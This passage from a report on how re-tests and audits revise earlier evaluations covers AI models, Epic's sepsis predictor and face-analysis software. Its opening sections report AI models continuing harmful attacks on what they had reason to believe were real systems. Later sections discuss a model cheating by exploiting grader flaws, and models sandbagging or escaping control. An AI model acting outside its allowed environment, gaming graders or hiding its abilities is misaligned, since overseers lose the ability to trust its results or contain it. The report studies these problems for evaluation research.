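Rereading transcripts can also change how an incident is interpreted. In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' behaviour. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and their written reasoning suggested most of them believed it. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

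The company had meanwhile used the old transcripts for experiments. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from those transcripts, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps.

Researchers then edited the transcript just before the model committed to its harmful plan and let it continue from there. When they added more evidence that the internet was real, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time, the same as without the added evidence. It abandoned its original route only when told outright in a message that it had reached the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan.

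Another experiment weakened a reassuring finding. In July, Anthropic had noted that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. When researchers restarted the model from that point many times, it backed away in only about 5.5% of the attempts, which means the original run was unusual. Even a complete archive records only one of the many things a model might have done in each run, so researchers also need the model itself to measure how typical a recorded action was.

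These experiments have limits. The restarted model starts from a transcript that already contains bad behaviour, which may encourage it to continue, and another AI model simulates the outside systems' responses. AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions, such as the 11% and the 88%, more than any single percentage.

### METR's revised time horizons

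METR has repeatedly revised its estimates of models' 50% time horizons. In January 2026, it measured older models again using a new version of its task suite, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 137 minutes to 214, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320. GPT-4's fell from about 5 minutes to 3.5. METR had to run the models on the added tasks, so this was partly a re-test.

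The revision made progress look faster because it lowered an early score and raised later ones, although the models themselves had not changed. The old figures imply that scores doubled roughly every six months between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and GPT-5's in August 2025, while the new figures imply roughly every five months. Using more models, METR estimated that scores had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

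Then, in March, METR corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. To see how a change in the statistics alone can matter so much, suppose a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks and the suite has few longer ones. METR has to extend a curve to find where success falls to 50%. In a logistic curve, the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles:

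ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h ÷ t),

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. With β = 0.8, the horizon in this example is about 13.3 hours. With β = 1, it is about 10.5 hours, or 21% lower, although the model's results on four-hour tasks are the same. The effect is largest for the most capable models, whose horizons lie near or beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

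### When the model cheats

METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, vary far more, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. A model might cheat by exploiting a flaw in the grading software so that an unfinished task registers as complete.

Testers can count a run in which the model cheats as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves six honestly, fails six honestly and cheats on eight. Its success rate is 30% (6 of 20) if cheating counts as failure, 50% (6 of 12) if testers leave those runs out, and 70% (14 of 20) if cheating counts as success. If these tasks take about ten hours each, the model's time horizon would be below, at or above ten hours, depending only on the grading rule.

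Counting cheating as failure credits the model only with tasks it showed it could do, so the score is a sound minimum. The model might have solved some of the others honestly if the shortcut had been blocked. Leaving out the runs where it cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when honest work is going badly. The same problem arises with runs that exhaust their token budget. Counting cheating as success mixes the ability to do the task with the ability to fool the grader, which may itself be worrying but should be measured separately.

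METR did not consider its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. They ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, which is too wide a range to support a release decision that depends on any threshold in between. Rescoring the old runs under a new rule can show how much the estimate depends on the rule, but measuring what the model could do without exploiting loopholes would take new runs with those loopholes closed.

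### Tests that reject correct answers

Faulty grading can also make a model look less capable than it is. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The company examined 138 of the 500 problems, selected because models often failed to solve them. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might require a function name that isn't in the problem description.

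If those tests rejected every correct solution except the official one, a model that fixed every bug in its own way would score only about 84%. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately picked problems that were likely to be faulty. The audit shows that at least 16% of all 500 problems are faulty, but the rate among the 362 problems it did not cover is unknown.

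OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores, while tests that reject correct answers lower them. A model that remembers the official solution can pass even those tests, so it may outscore a model that is better at coding but has never seen the problem. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

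Auditors' choice of which results to check affects whether they find scores that were too low or too high. OpenAI concentrated on problems that models failed, which was a good way to find tests that were too strict. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be among the problems that models appeared to solve. To find out whether a safety evaluation's score was too high or too low, an auditor therefore has to check a random sample of the successes as well as the failures.

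## How have companies and auditors disagreed over audits of systems in use?

A company whose product does badly in an outside audit can reply that the auditors tested the wrong thing. Such replies can be checked in two disputes from before large language models, because researchers kept testing the products or their successors. One dispute was about software that warns hospitals of sepsis, and the other was about software that labels faces as male or female.

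### The sepsis model at Michigan

Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Each hospital chooses the minimum score that triggers an alert. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model by 2021.

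*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had two signs of inflammation and one of organ damage within six hours, along with a relevant diagnosis code. In total, 2,552 stays (7%) met this definition.

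The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic's internal documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one case.

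Epic objected that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also told Tech Brew (2021) that the analysis left out the validation and tuning hospitals must do before deploying the model.

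A hospital committee at Michigan had chosen the threshold, which was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

The objection about tuning is stronger, but it helps Epic less than it seems to. The first version of the model gave each input the same weight at every hospital. A hospital could change when alerts fired and who received them, but the model would still rank patients the same way unless the hospital had connected the inputs wrongly. If every hospital has to validate the model for itself, Epic's own figures were never a reliable guide to how it would perform at any one hospital.

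Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so an alert could have mattered a great deal. But the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, about 38 for each of these patients.

### When does sepsis begin?

The two sides also measured different outcomes. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and doctors sometimes miss it. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and of little clinical use, though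 he did not think its analysis was wrong.

Timing mattered even more than the first study had suggested. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the same model at the same hospital on 77,582 stays, changing only which of its predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
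|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes predictions made after the patient had sepsis, so its high score has no clinical value. The model did no better than guessing in the third row, which comes closest to what a hospital wants from a warning system. In about 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the patient's score.

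Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurred because the hospital knows less about a patient early in the stay. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about what clinicians had ordered. Its performance fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Roughly 0.06 of the drop for Epic's model may therefore reflect its reliance on doctors' decisions.

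Results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the original model and found an AUROC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). Chance explained almost none of the variation between sites. One likely reason, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, is that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Michigan's low score was therefore not a chance result, but the model could have performed much better at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

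A hospital contributor to AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech* argues that validation studies test a model "in a vacuum" and miss how it helps a care team. This is a fair point, because a mediocre warning might still prompt a useful second look at a patient. Showing this benefit requires comparing patients' treatment or survival with and without the alerts. Kamran and colleagues cite one such study of Epic's model, which found that patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner with the alerts.

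### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It had changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, an international consensus standard. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that this standard did not exist when it developed the first model. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

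*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time outside testers broadly confirmed the developer's figures.

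It was important to run both versions on the same patients because the definition of sepsis had also changed. Michigan's scores of 0.63 in 2021 and 0.82 in 2026 are not directly comparable, since they came from different models, patients and definitions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) measured how much the definition alone can change the score. At the Mass General Brigham hospitals, the new version scored 0.85 by the CDC's surveillance definition, 0.89 by Sepsis-3 and 0.94 by a definition based on Medicare's quality rules.

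The new version also seems to rely less on doctors' decisions. The Sepsis-3 score did not fall when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. That is still far above the old model's 0.47 at Michigan, although the hospitals and definitions differ.

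The four-site results may somewhat overstate the new version's performance. Its alerts could have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which the researchers used to help identify sepsis, though the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after hospitals introduced it. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. Following Epic's advice, the researchers also excluded patients who met the criteria within an hour of evaluation and had no blood count yet. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. At a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases, the model would catch only about 42% of all cases (0.6 × 0.7). This matters less if many of the excluded patients were so obviously ill on arrival that staff needed no warning.

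False alarms remain common. When set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The score threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a threshold that works at one hospital could fail badly at another. This supports what Epic said in 2021 about local tuning. But all four sites had trained the new version on their own patients, so the study can't show how it performs without local training.

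### Faces labelled male or female

The second dispute began with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In two existing collections of test photographs, 80% and 86% of the people were lighter-skinned, so a system could do well on them while failing on darker faces. The researchers assembled a more balanced set of photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and classified each face by skin type and gender. The main result was that the software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, a gap that an overall error rate would have hidden.

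The follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), re-tested the three companies' systems on the same photographs and added systems from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for the two groups that differed most.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, follow-up | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Lighter-skinned men, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
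| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 0.0% |

All three companies had updated their software within seven months of the first audit, so the follow-up tested new versions. The earlier figures were correct for the versions that had been replaced. Both audits used the same photographs, so an easier test cannot explain the improvement. But a company that knew what the test looked like could have improved more on posed portraits of politicians than on ordinary snapshots, and only a test with new photographs would show that.

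### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the follow-up in January 2019. Matt Wood, an executive at its cloud-computing business, argued that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, and that their results could not be used to judge facial recognition, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. Critics were mainly worried about recognition because Amazon was selling it to the police. Wood also objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version and had not used the 99% confidence threshold that Amazon recommended to police.

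Buolamwini replied that if one of a company's face products shows bias on one task, its other face products are unlikely to be free of it. Amazon was right that labeling gender and recognizing faces are different tasks, and nobody can calculate the rate of false matches in a police search from a 31% error rate for gender. But Amazon also sold the gender labeling that the audit tested, and the result was a good reason to test recognition separately for each group.

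The argument about thresholds is harder to settle, because a threshold changes what counts as an error. Suppose the software mislabels 31 of 100 women, and a strict threshold makes it withhold 25 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones. Only 6 of the remaining 55 answers are wrong, so the error rate falls from 31% to 11%, but 45 women get no answer. A fair report would give both the error rate and the share of people who get no answer for each group, since the software might withhold answers far more often for darker-skinned women than for anyone else.

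Amazon's 99% threshold was also only a recommendation for face matching, and customers could ignore it. A sheriff's office in Oregon that used the software said in 2019 that it set no threshold. A test at 99% would not have measured the software as such a customer used it. The Michigan researchers avoided this problem by testing Epic's model at the threshold their hospital had chosen.

Amazon said its own tests of a newer version had found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups. That could be true without contradicting the follow-up, which tested an outdated version. Someone would have had to run the newer version on the same photographs to find out whether it had closed the gap.

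### Did the audits cause the improvements?

The evidence that public naming helped is stronger for face analysis. At the three companies that the first audit named, error rates for darker-skinned women, the group with the most errors in that audit, quickly fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon, which the first audit had not named, had an error rate for this group in the follow-up close to the rates IBM and Face++ had in the first audit.

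This comparison is limited because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos the first time, so there is no way to tell whether they had also improved. They could have read *Gender Shades* and acted on it, which would mean the audit had affected the comparison group too. The gap between IBM's 17.0% and Kairos's 22.5% could also be due to chance, since the photographs included only 271 darker-skinned women. A stronger study would test more companies privately, publish the results for a random half, and then test them all again. Raji and Buolamwini write in *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023) that researchers still struggle to understand what effect such audits have in the real world.

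Later decisions by the same companies are even harder to trace to the audits. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year. Amazon explained its decision by calling for stronger regulation and conceded nothing about accuracy. It later extended the suspension indefinitely. In 2022, Microsoft announced it would withdraw gender labelling, the feature on which it had done best in the follow-up audit.

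Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on the second version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. If so, the study did not start the project, but it may still have influenced the result, since Epic changed the definition of sepsis and the advice on local training, both of which had been in dispute. Epic has described the revision as an ordinary upgrade.

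A better version also helps only the hospitals that install it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new model and more than 100 were still using the original.

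## What does a worse result say about the first evaluation and about the risk?

When a re-test gives a worse result than the first evaluation, the first evaluation may have been poor by the standards of its day. It may have been sound at the time but now be out of date, because elicitation methods have since improved or become cheaper. Or it may still be sound, but people read more into it than it showed. This may be what happened with Epic's original figures for its sepsis model, since one of the Michigan critics disputed only the definition of sepsis behind them, not the analysis.

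### Poor, expired or over-read

Calling an evaluation poor implies that the testers could have done better at the time. The critic has to show that better methods already existed and that the attackers the testers had in mind could have afforded them. By this standard, Meta's CyberSecEval 2 was poor. Glazunov and Brand, whose tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests from 5% to 100%, cite research from 2021 and 2022 on letting models reason in writing, and from 2023 on letting them interact with a program. Meta published its benchmark in 2024 and allowed neither. The methods would have cost attackers little, because each of Glazunov and Brand's attempts ran to 16 steps at most.

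An evaluation has expired if nobody could reasonably have got the higher result when the model was first tested. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have often drawn out hidden abilities, "sometimes long after initial release". A long delay doesn't prove that the evaluation expired, since the method may have existed for years before anyone tried it on that model. A re-tester can check by testing the old model twice, once with only the techniques that were public at the time of the first test and once with today's. Suppose the first score was 10%, the old techniques now give 22% and the new ones 30%. The first testers could have got 12 of the 20 extra points, so their evaluation was partly poor. It has also partly expired, because the other 8 points required newer techniques.

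Critics can show that people over-read an evaluation by comparing what the evaluators claimed with what others concluded from it. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), now CAISI and the AI Security Institute, tested a version of OpenAI's o1 before its release. They called their results a partial assessment at one point in time and warned against taking them as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. METR reported that o1-preview did no better on its tasks than the best public model it had evaluated, but added that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities. These statements would still be correct if a later test found that either model could do more, but anyone who had cited the evaluations as proof of safety would have been mistaken.

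Such a disclaimer protects the evaluators more than the public. The evaluators have said that their test gives no reason to think the model is safe, so a developer that releases a model after such a test still needs a reason from elsewhere.

A critic also needs to rule out a faulty re-test, because flawed tasks can inflate the new score. An unintended easy solution in Meta's memory corruption tasks had this effect.

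### A rise from 10% to 30%

A higher score changes the release decision only if it moves the model across the capability threshold. Suppose a model solved 10% of 100 hacking tasks before release and 30% of the same tasks in a sound re-test. If the threshold is 20%, the model has crossed it, and the developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to need stronger protection. If the threshold is 40%, the model still has not been shown to cross it, but the gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 10.

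The 95% interval around the first score of 10 in 100 runs from about 4% to 16%, so it gave the first testers no sign that the model might reach the 20% threshold. That interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's answers, but not for a better scaffold or a larger budget. The interval around the new score runs from about 21% to 39%, so its upper end is just below the 40% threshold even without further improvements in elicitation.

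A participant in the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* suggests a forecast instead. Evaluators would predict a range for the model's abilities and treat the model differently if the 95% upper bound crossed the threshold. The participant thinks evaluators can make such probabilistic predictions but can't give a strict guarantee that holds against all future elicitation. In the example, suppose the first testers had forecast that better methods might raise the model's score to as much as 35%. They would have withheld clearance at a threshold of 20% and granted it at 40%. The re-test's 30% falls within their forecast, so it would confirm their judgement in both cases, even though the score has tripled.

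With a fixed safety margin of 15 points, the 40% case is less comfortable, because adding the margin to the new score gives 45%, which is over the threshold. The developer could argue that the re-test left little room for further improvement, so a smaller margin is now enough. But the old margin has just proved too small, so the developer would need separate evidence for this, such as a score that stays flat when testers multiply the token budget.

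### How strong a test has to be

A low score limits the risk only if the testers were at least as good at bringing out dangerous abilities as anyone in the real deployment will be. Barnett and Thiergart made this point about human attackers. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* works it out in more detail and extends it to models that hold back abilities during a test. (Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to deceive their developers.)

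In Redwood's account, an evaluation has four steps. The developer first chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into the company's code each month. Second, it builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous activity or contains easier parts of it. Third, it elicits the best performance it can on that task, replacing the people and models it doesn't trust with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in at least as dangerous as they are. Finally, it uses the result to estimate an upper limit on the risk measure.

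To judge from a red team's results what human attackers could do, evaluators have to compare the two groups' labour and skill. Redwood imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all such terrorists, and its members are probably more skilled, so whatever the team can't get the model to do, the terrorists probably can't either. The same result would not support that conclusion about a government's hacking unit.

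The comparison also goes out of date because outside researchers keep publishing better scaffolds and training methods. Redwood Research doubts that any red team could substitute for the whole field of machine-learning research. But if the weights stay secure on the developer's servers, the red team can still read the same papers as the terrorists, repeat the test as methods improve, and alert the developer in time to add protections or withdraw the model.

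Once the developer has published the weights, it can repeat the test but can't act on the result, because people keep their copies. So the original test would have to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. Redwood suggests forecasting improvements as well as monitoring them, and for an open model the safety argument has to depend almost entirely on the forecast. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to try to account for attackers with budgets in the millions of dollars, but this covered only the methods available in 2025.

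Redwood separately considers causes that lie in the model itself. A model might do better in deployment than in testing because it was sandbagging, retained some aversion to harmful tasks, or had learned to imitate humans less able than itself. Training a model to help with every request should remove a general aversion to harm, since the aversion would also show up during that training. A model that underperforms only on a few strategically important tasks is harder to correct. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the rest. If the model holds back only on colluding with other models, and that task is in the test set, the training may not correct the underperformance.

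Fine-tuning on human examples has another weakness, even when the model isn't deceptive. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to copy the humans might lose a strategy that suits it better. Redwood thinks developers could also use reinforcement learning to search for such strategies, but there may be too many to try. Testing an elicitation method on models with planted abilities helps to check it, but researchers can only plant abilities they already know how to bring out.

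Redwood calls the effectiveness of elicitation a "messy empirical question" and accepts that a safety margin can cover some remaining underperformance. Its account is most useful for judging what a re-test has overturned. If the re-testers had no more skill, money or access than the attackers in the developer's original argument, the developer's red team was too weak. If the re-testers had far more, the original limit may still hold for those attackers.

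### What company reports leave unexplained

To apply any of this, a reader needs to know the developer's threshold and which attackers the developer had in mind. Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies usually leave this out. For example, OpenAI reported that its model o3 did well on the first of four biology tests and matched or beat the human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why these results put o3 below that level or what score would have put it above.

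Stein-Perlman makes similar complaints about Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them to human performance. Anthropic stated that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold of concern and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but being less capable doesn't show that it was safe. He accepts that Google DeepMind's hacking results were low enough to suggest that the model lacked dangerous abilities, though the company did not give its thresholds there either.

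Comparing a new model with older ones can also miss risk. OpenAI (2025) reported before releasing GPT-4.5 that its safety evaluations had found no significant increase in risk "compared to existing models". That comparison could be accurate even if the tests underestimated every model. But it would be falsely reassuring if the tests missed more of the new model's ability than of the older models' ability. Testers found such a difference between newer and older models when they raised the token budget in hacking tests.

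Stein-Perlman also gives examples of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from Sonnet 3.7, while METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, though Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says that public information does not allow a systematic analysis, so the examples show that serious under-elicitation occurs but not how often.

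The companies do have some answers. For one set of hacking puzzles, Anthropic gave the kind of reason Stein-Perlman asks for. It argued that a model that can't solve them is unlikely to carry out attacks alone or help experts much, because real systems run more complex software and resist repeated intrusion. This is a good argument, but it only applies while a well-elicited model fails the puzzles.

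Companies can also share their reasons with outsiders in confidence. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and the answers increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR also contributed to OpenAI's risk assessment of gpt-oss (METR, 2025) and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. This answers part of the criticism, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement of unpublished evidence.

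At least one such judgement has passed a later check. After testing GPT-5 in August 2025, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and escaping control. In November, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged it a low-risk incremental improvement of this kind. Its 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend. The check covers only three months, and METR was assessing its own forecast.

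The companies' strongest defence may be that their tests overstate what the models can do in practice. A reader who replied to Stein-Perlman argued that high thresholds are justified because real work requires a long memory and continuous learning, which the tests don't measure. If so, a company could reasonably clear a model that beats experts on written questions. But it would have to state this argument openly and produce evidence for it, since otherwise it could raise the threshold each time a model reached it.

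Even a well-explained capability test leaves out some risks. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is probably necessary but not sufficient. Someone could steal the weights as soon as they exist, employees could misuse the model inside the company, and a model with goals of its own could sabotage research before any customer gets access. If a re-test finds a dangerous ability a year after release, people inside the company have had access to it for longer than the public has. METR therefore recommended testing earlier, forecasting future models' abilities, securing the weights and being more open about internal use. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes studying incidents inside companies, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the companies' own research.

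### Why a higher score may not mean more harm

A re-test can show that the first score was too low without showing that anyone is in greater danger. Glazunov and Brand reached a perfect score on the buffer overflows, yet wrote that such tools needed substantial progress before they would meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work. They compared solving the puzzles to running a narrowly targeted automated test as part of a human's review. They were judging the models of 2024, and models have since broken into real organisations' systems. Still, their example shows that an evaluation can badly underestimate a model's score while being roughly right about the risk at the time.

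The same gap exists in biology, where many tests consist of written questions but the dangerous work happens in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 of them could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants got safety training and a list of goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed.

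The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The success rate with language models was therefore 0.79 times the rate with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

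The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant benefit is therefore weak evidence that the models didn't help.

Some other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the language-model group. Finally, they pooled the tasks in a statistical model chosen after seeing the results, and estimated that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely,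 with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The participants' records suggest why models that scored well on tests did not help them more. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that text describes poorly. People who used the language models more did not do better at cell culture. Experts may get more out of the same models, since they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer.

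Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial as an estimate of the worst case. The trial used models from mid-2025, and participants had four hours of training in using them and no specialised software. But it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder. If a repeat with newer models found a large benefit, the 2025 trial would not be a poor one, because the two trials would have measured different models. Taking the 2025 trial as proof that language models can't help novices would be reading too much into it.

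A large rise in a test score can mean only a small change in outcomes. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of getting through the planning stage of a project and a 5% chance of getting through the laboratory stage. If a model raises the chance of success at planning to 90% but doesn't help with the laboratory work, the chance of completing both stages rises from 2.5% to 4.5%. A written test of planning would show a gain of 40 points, while the overall gain is 2 points, or 20 more successes per 1,000 attempts. Whether that matters depends on how many people try and how much harm one success could do.

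### Which results people re-test and publish

Hindsight makes an old evaluation look worse than it was. After someone finds that one extra sentence in a prompt greatly improves the score, leaving it out looks careless, and people easily forget the hundreds of other sentences that would not have helped. A fairer reviewer would judge, without knowing the new result, whether the first team's methods were good enough for their time. If evaluators record which techniques they tried and why they stopped, later reviewers can see how the decision to stop looked at the time.

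Published re-tests probably also exaggerate how often evaluations fail, because reversals are more interesting than confirmations and so more likely to be published. Suppose teams re-test 100 evaluations and overturn 10. If they publish 90% of the reversals and 20% of the confirmations, readers will see 9 reversals and 18 confirmations. A third of evaluations will seem to fail, when only a tenth did.

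Researchers who re-test models also choose their targets, and they naturally try a new method where the old test looks weak and on models likely to do better with it. Glazunov and Brand re-tested only models from Meta's paper that had proved good at using tools, and left out the Mistral models because they could not get these to work reliably with their software. That was sensible for showing that Meta's method could miss an ability, but the gain for GPT-4 Turbo is weak evidence about the average model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the other model they re-tested from Meta's paper, hardly improved on the buffer overflow tests.

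Chance exaggerates the gap between the first score and a re-test when critics pick out surprisingly low scores. If 50 models would each solve 20% of a large pool of tasks, and each is tested on 100 of them, the lowest score will be around 11% by luck. A critic who re-tests only that model on new tasks from the pool will get 20% on average and seem to have found a 9-point gap, even without better elicitation.

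Repeating a measurement for every available model avoids much of this selection bias. When METR (2026) re-measured time horizons on a revised set of tasks, its estimates rose for some models and fell for others. A critic looking only for underestimated models would have reported only the increases.

Developers who check their own earlier work have more complicated motives. A company may want to defend a model it still sells, or to criticise an old method when it introduces a new one. Self-checks can still produce unwelcome results. For example, Google DeepMind raised its own score from 0.15 to 0.72, and Anthropic withdrew its claim about what its models had believed during the incidents it disclosed in July. But outsiders hear only about the checks a company chooses to publish.

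Outside evaluators have less reason to protect a product, but they depend on developers for access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version without the usual restrictions and could read the model's unedited reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published text. METR accepts no payment for this work, but it uses access and computing credit that companies provide. Its evaluations of openly available DeepSeek and Qwen models involved no company, which removes that conflict of interest.

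### What a representative sample would look like

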